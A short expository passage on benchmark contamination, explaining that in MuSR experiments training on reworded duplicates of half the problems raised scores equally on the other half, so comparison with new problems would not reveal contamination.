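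But a model can also benefit from reworded items without showing such a gap. In the MuSR experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, training on semantic duplicates of half the problems raised scores just as much on the other half. New problems of the same type would probably have become easier too, so comparing scores on the MuSR problems with scores on the new ones would have shown no sign of contamination.
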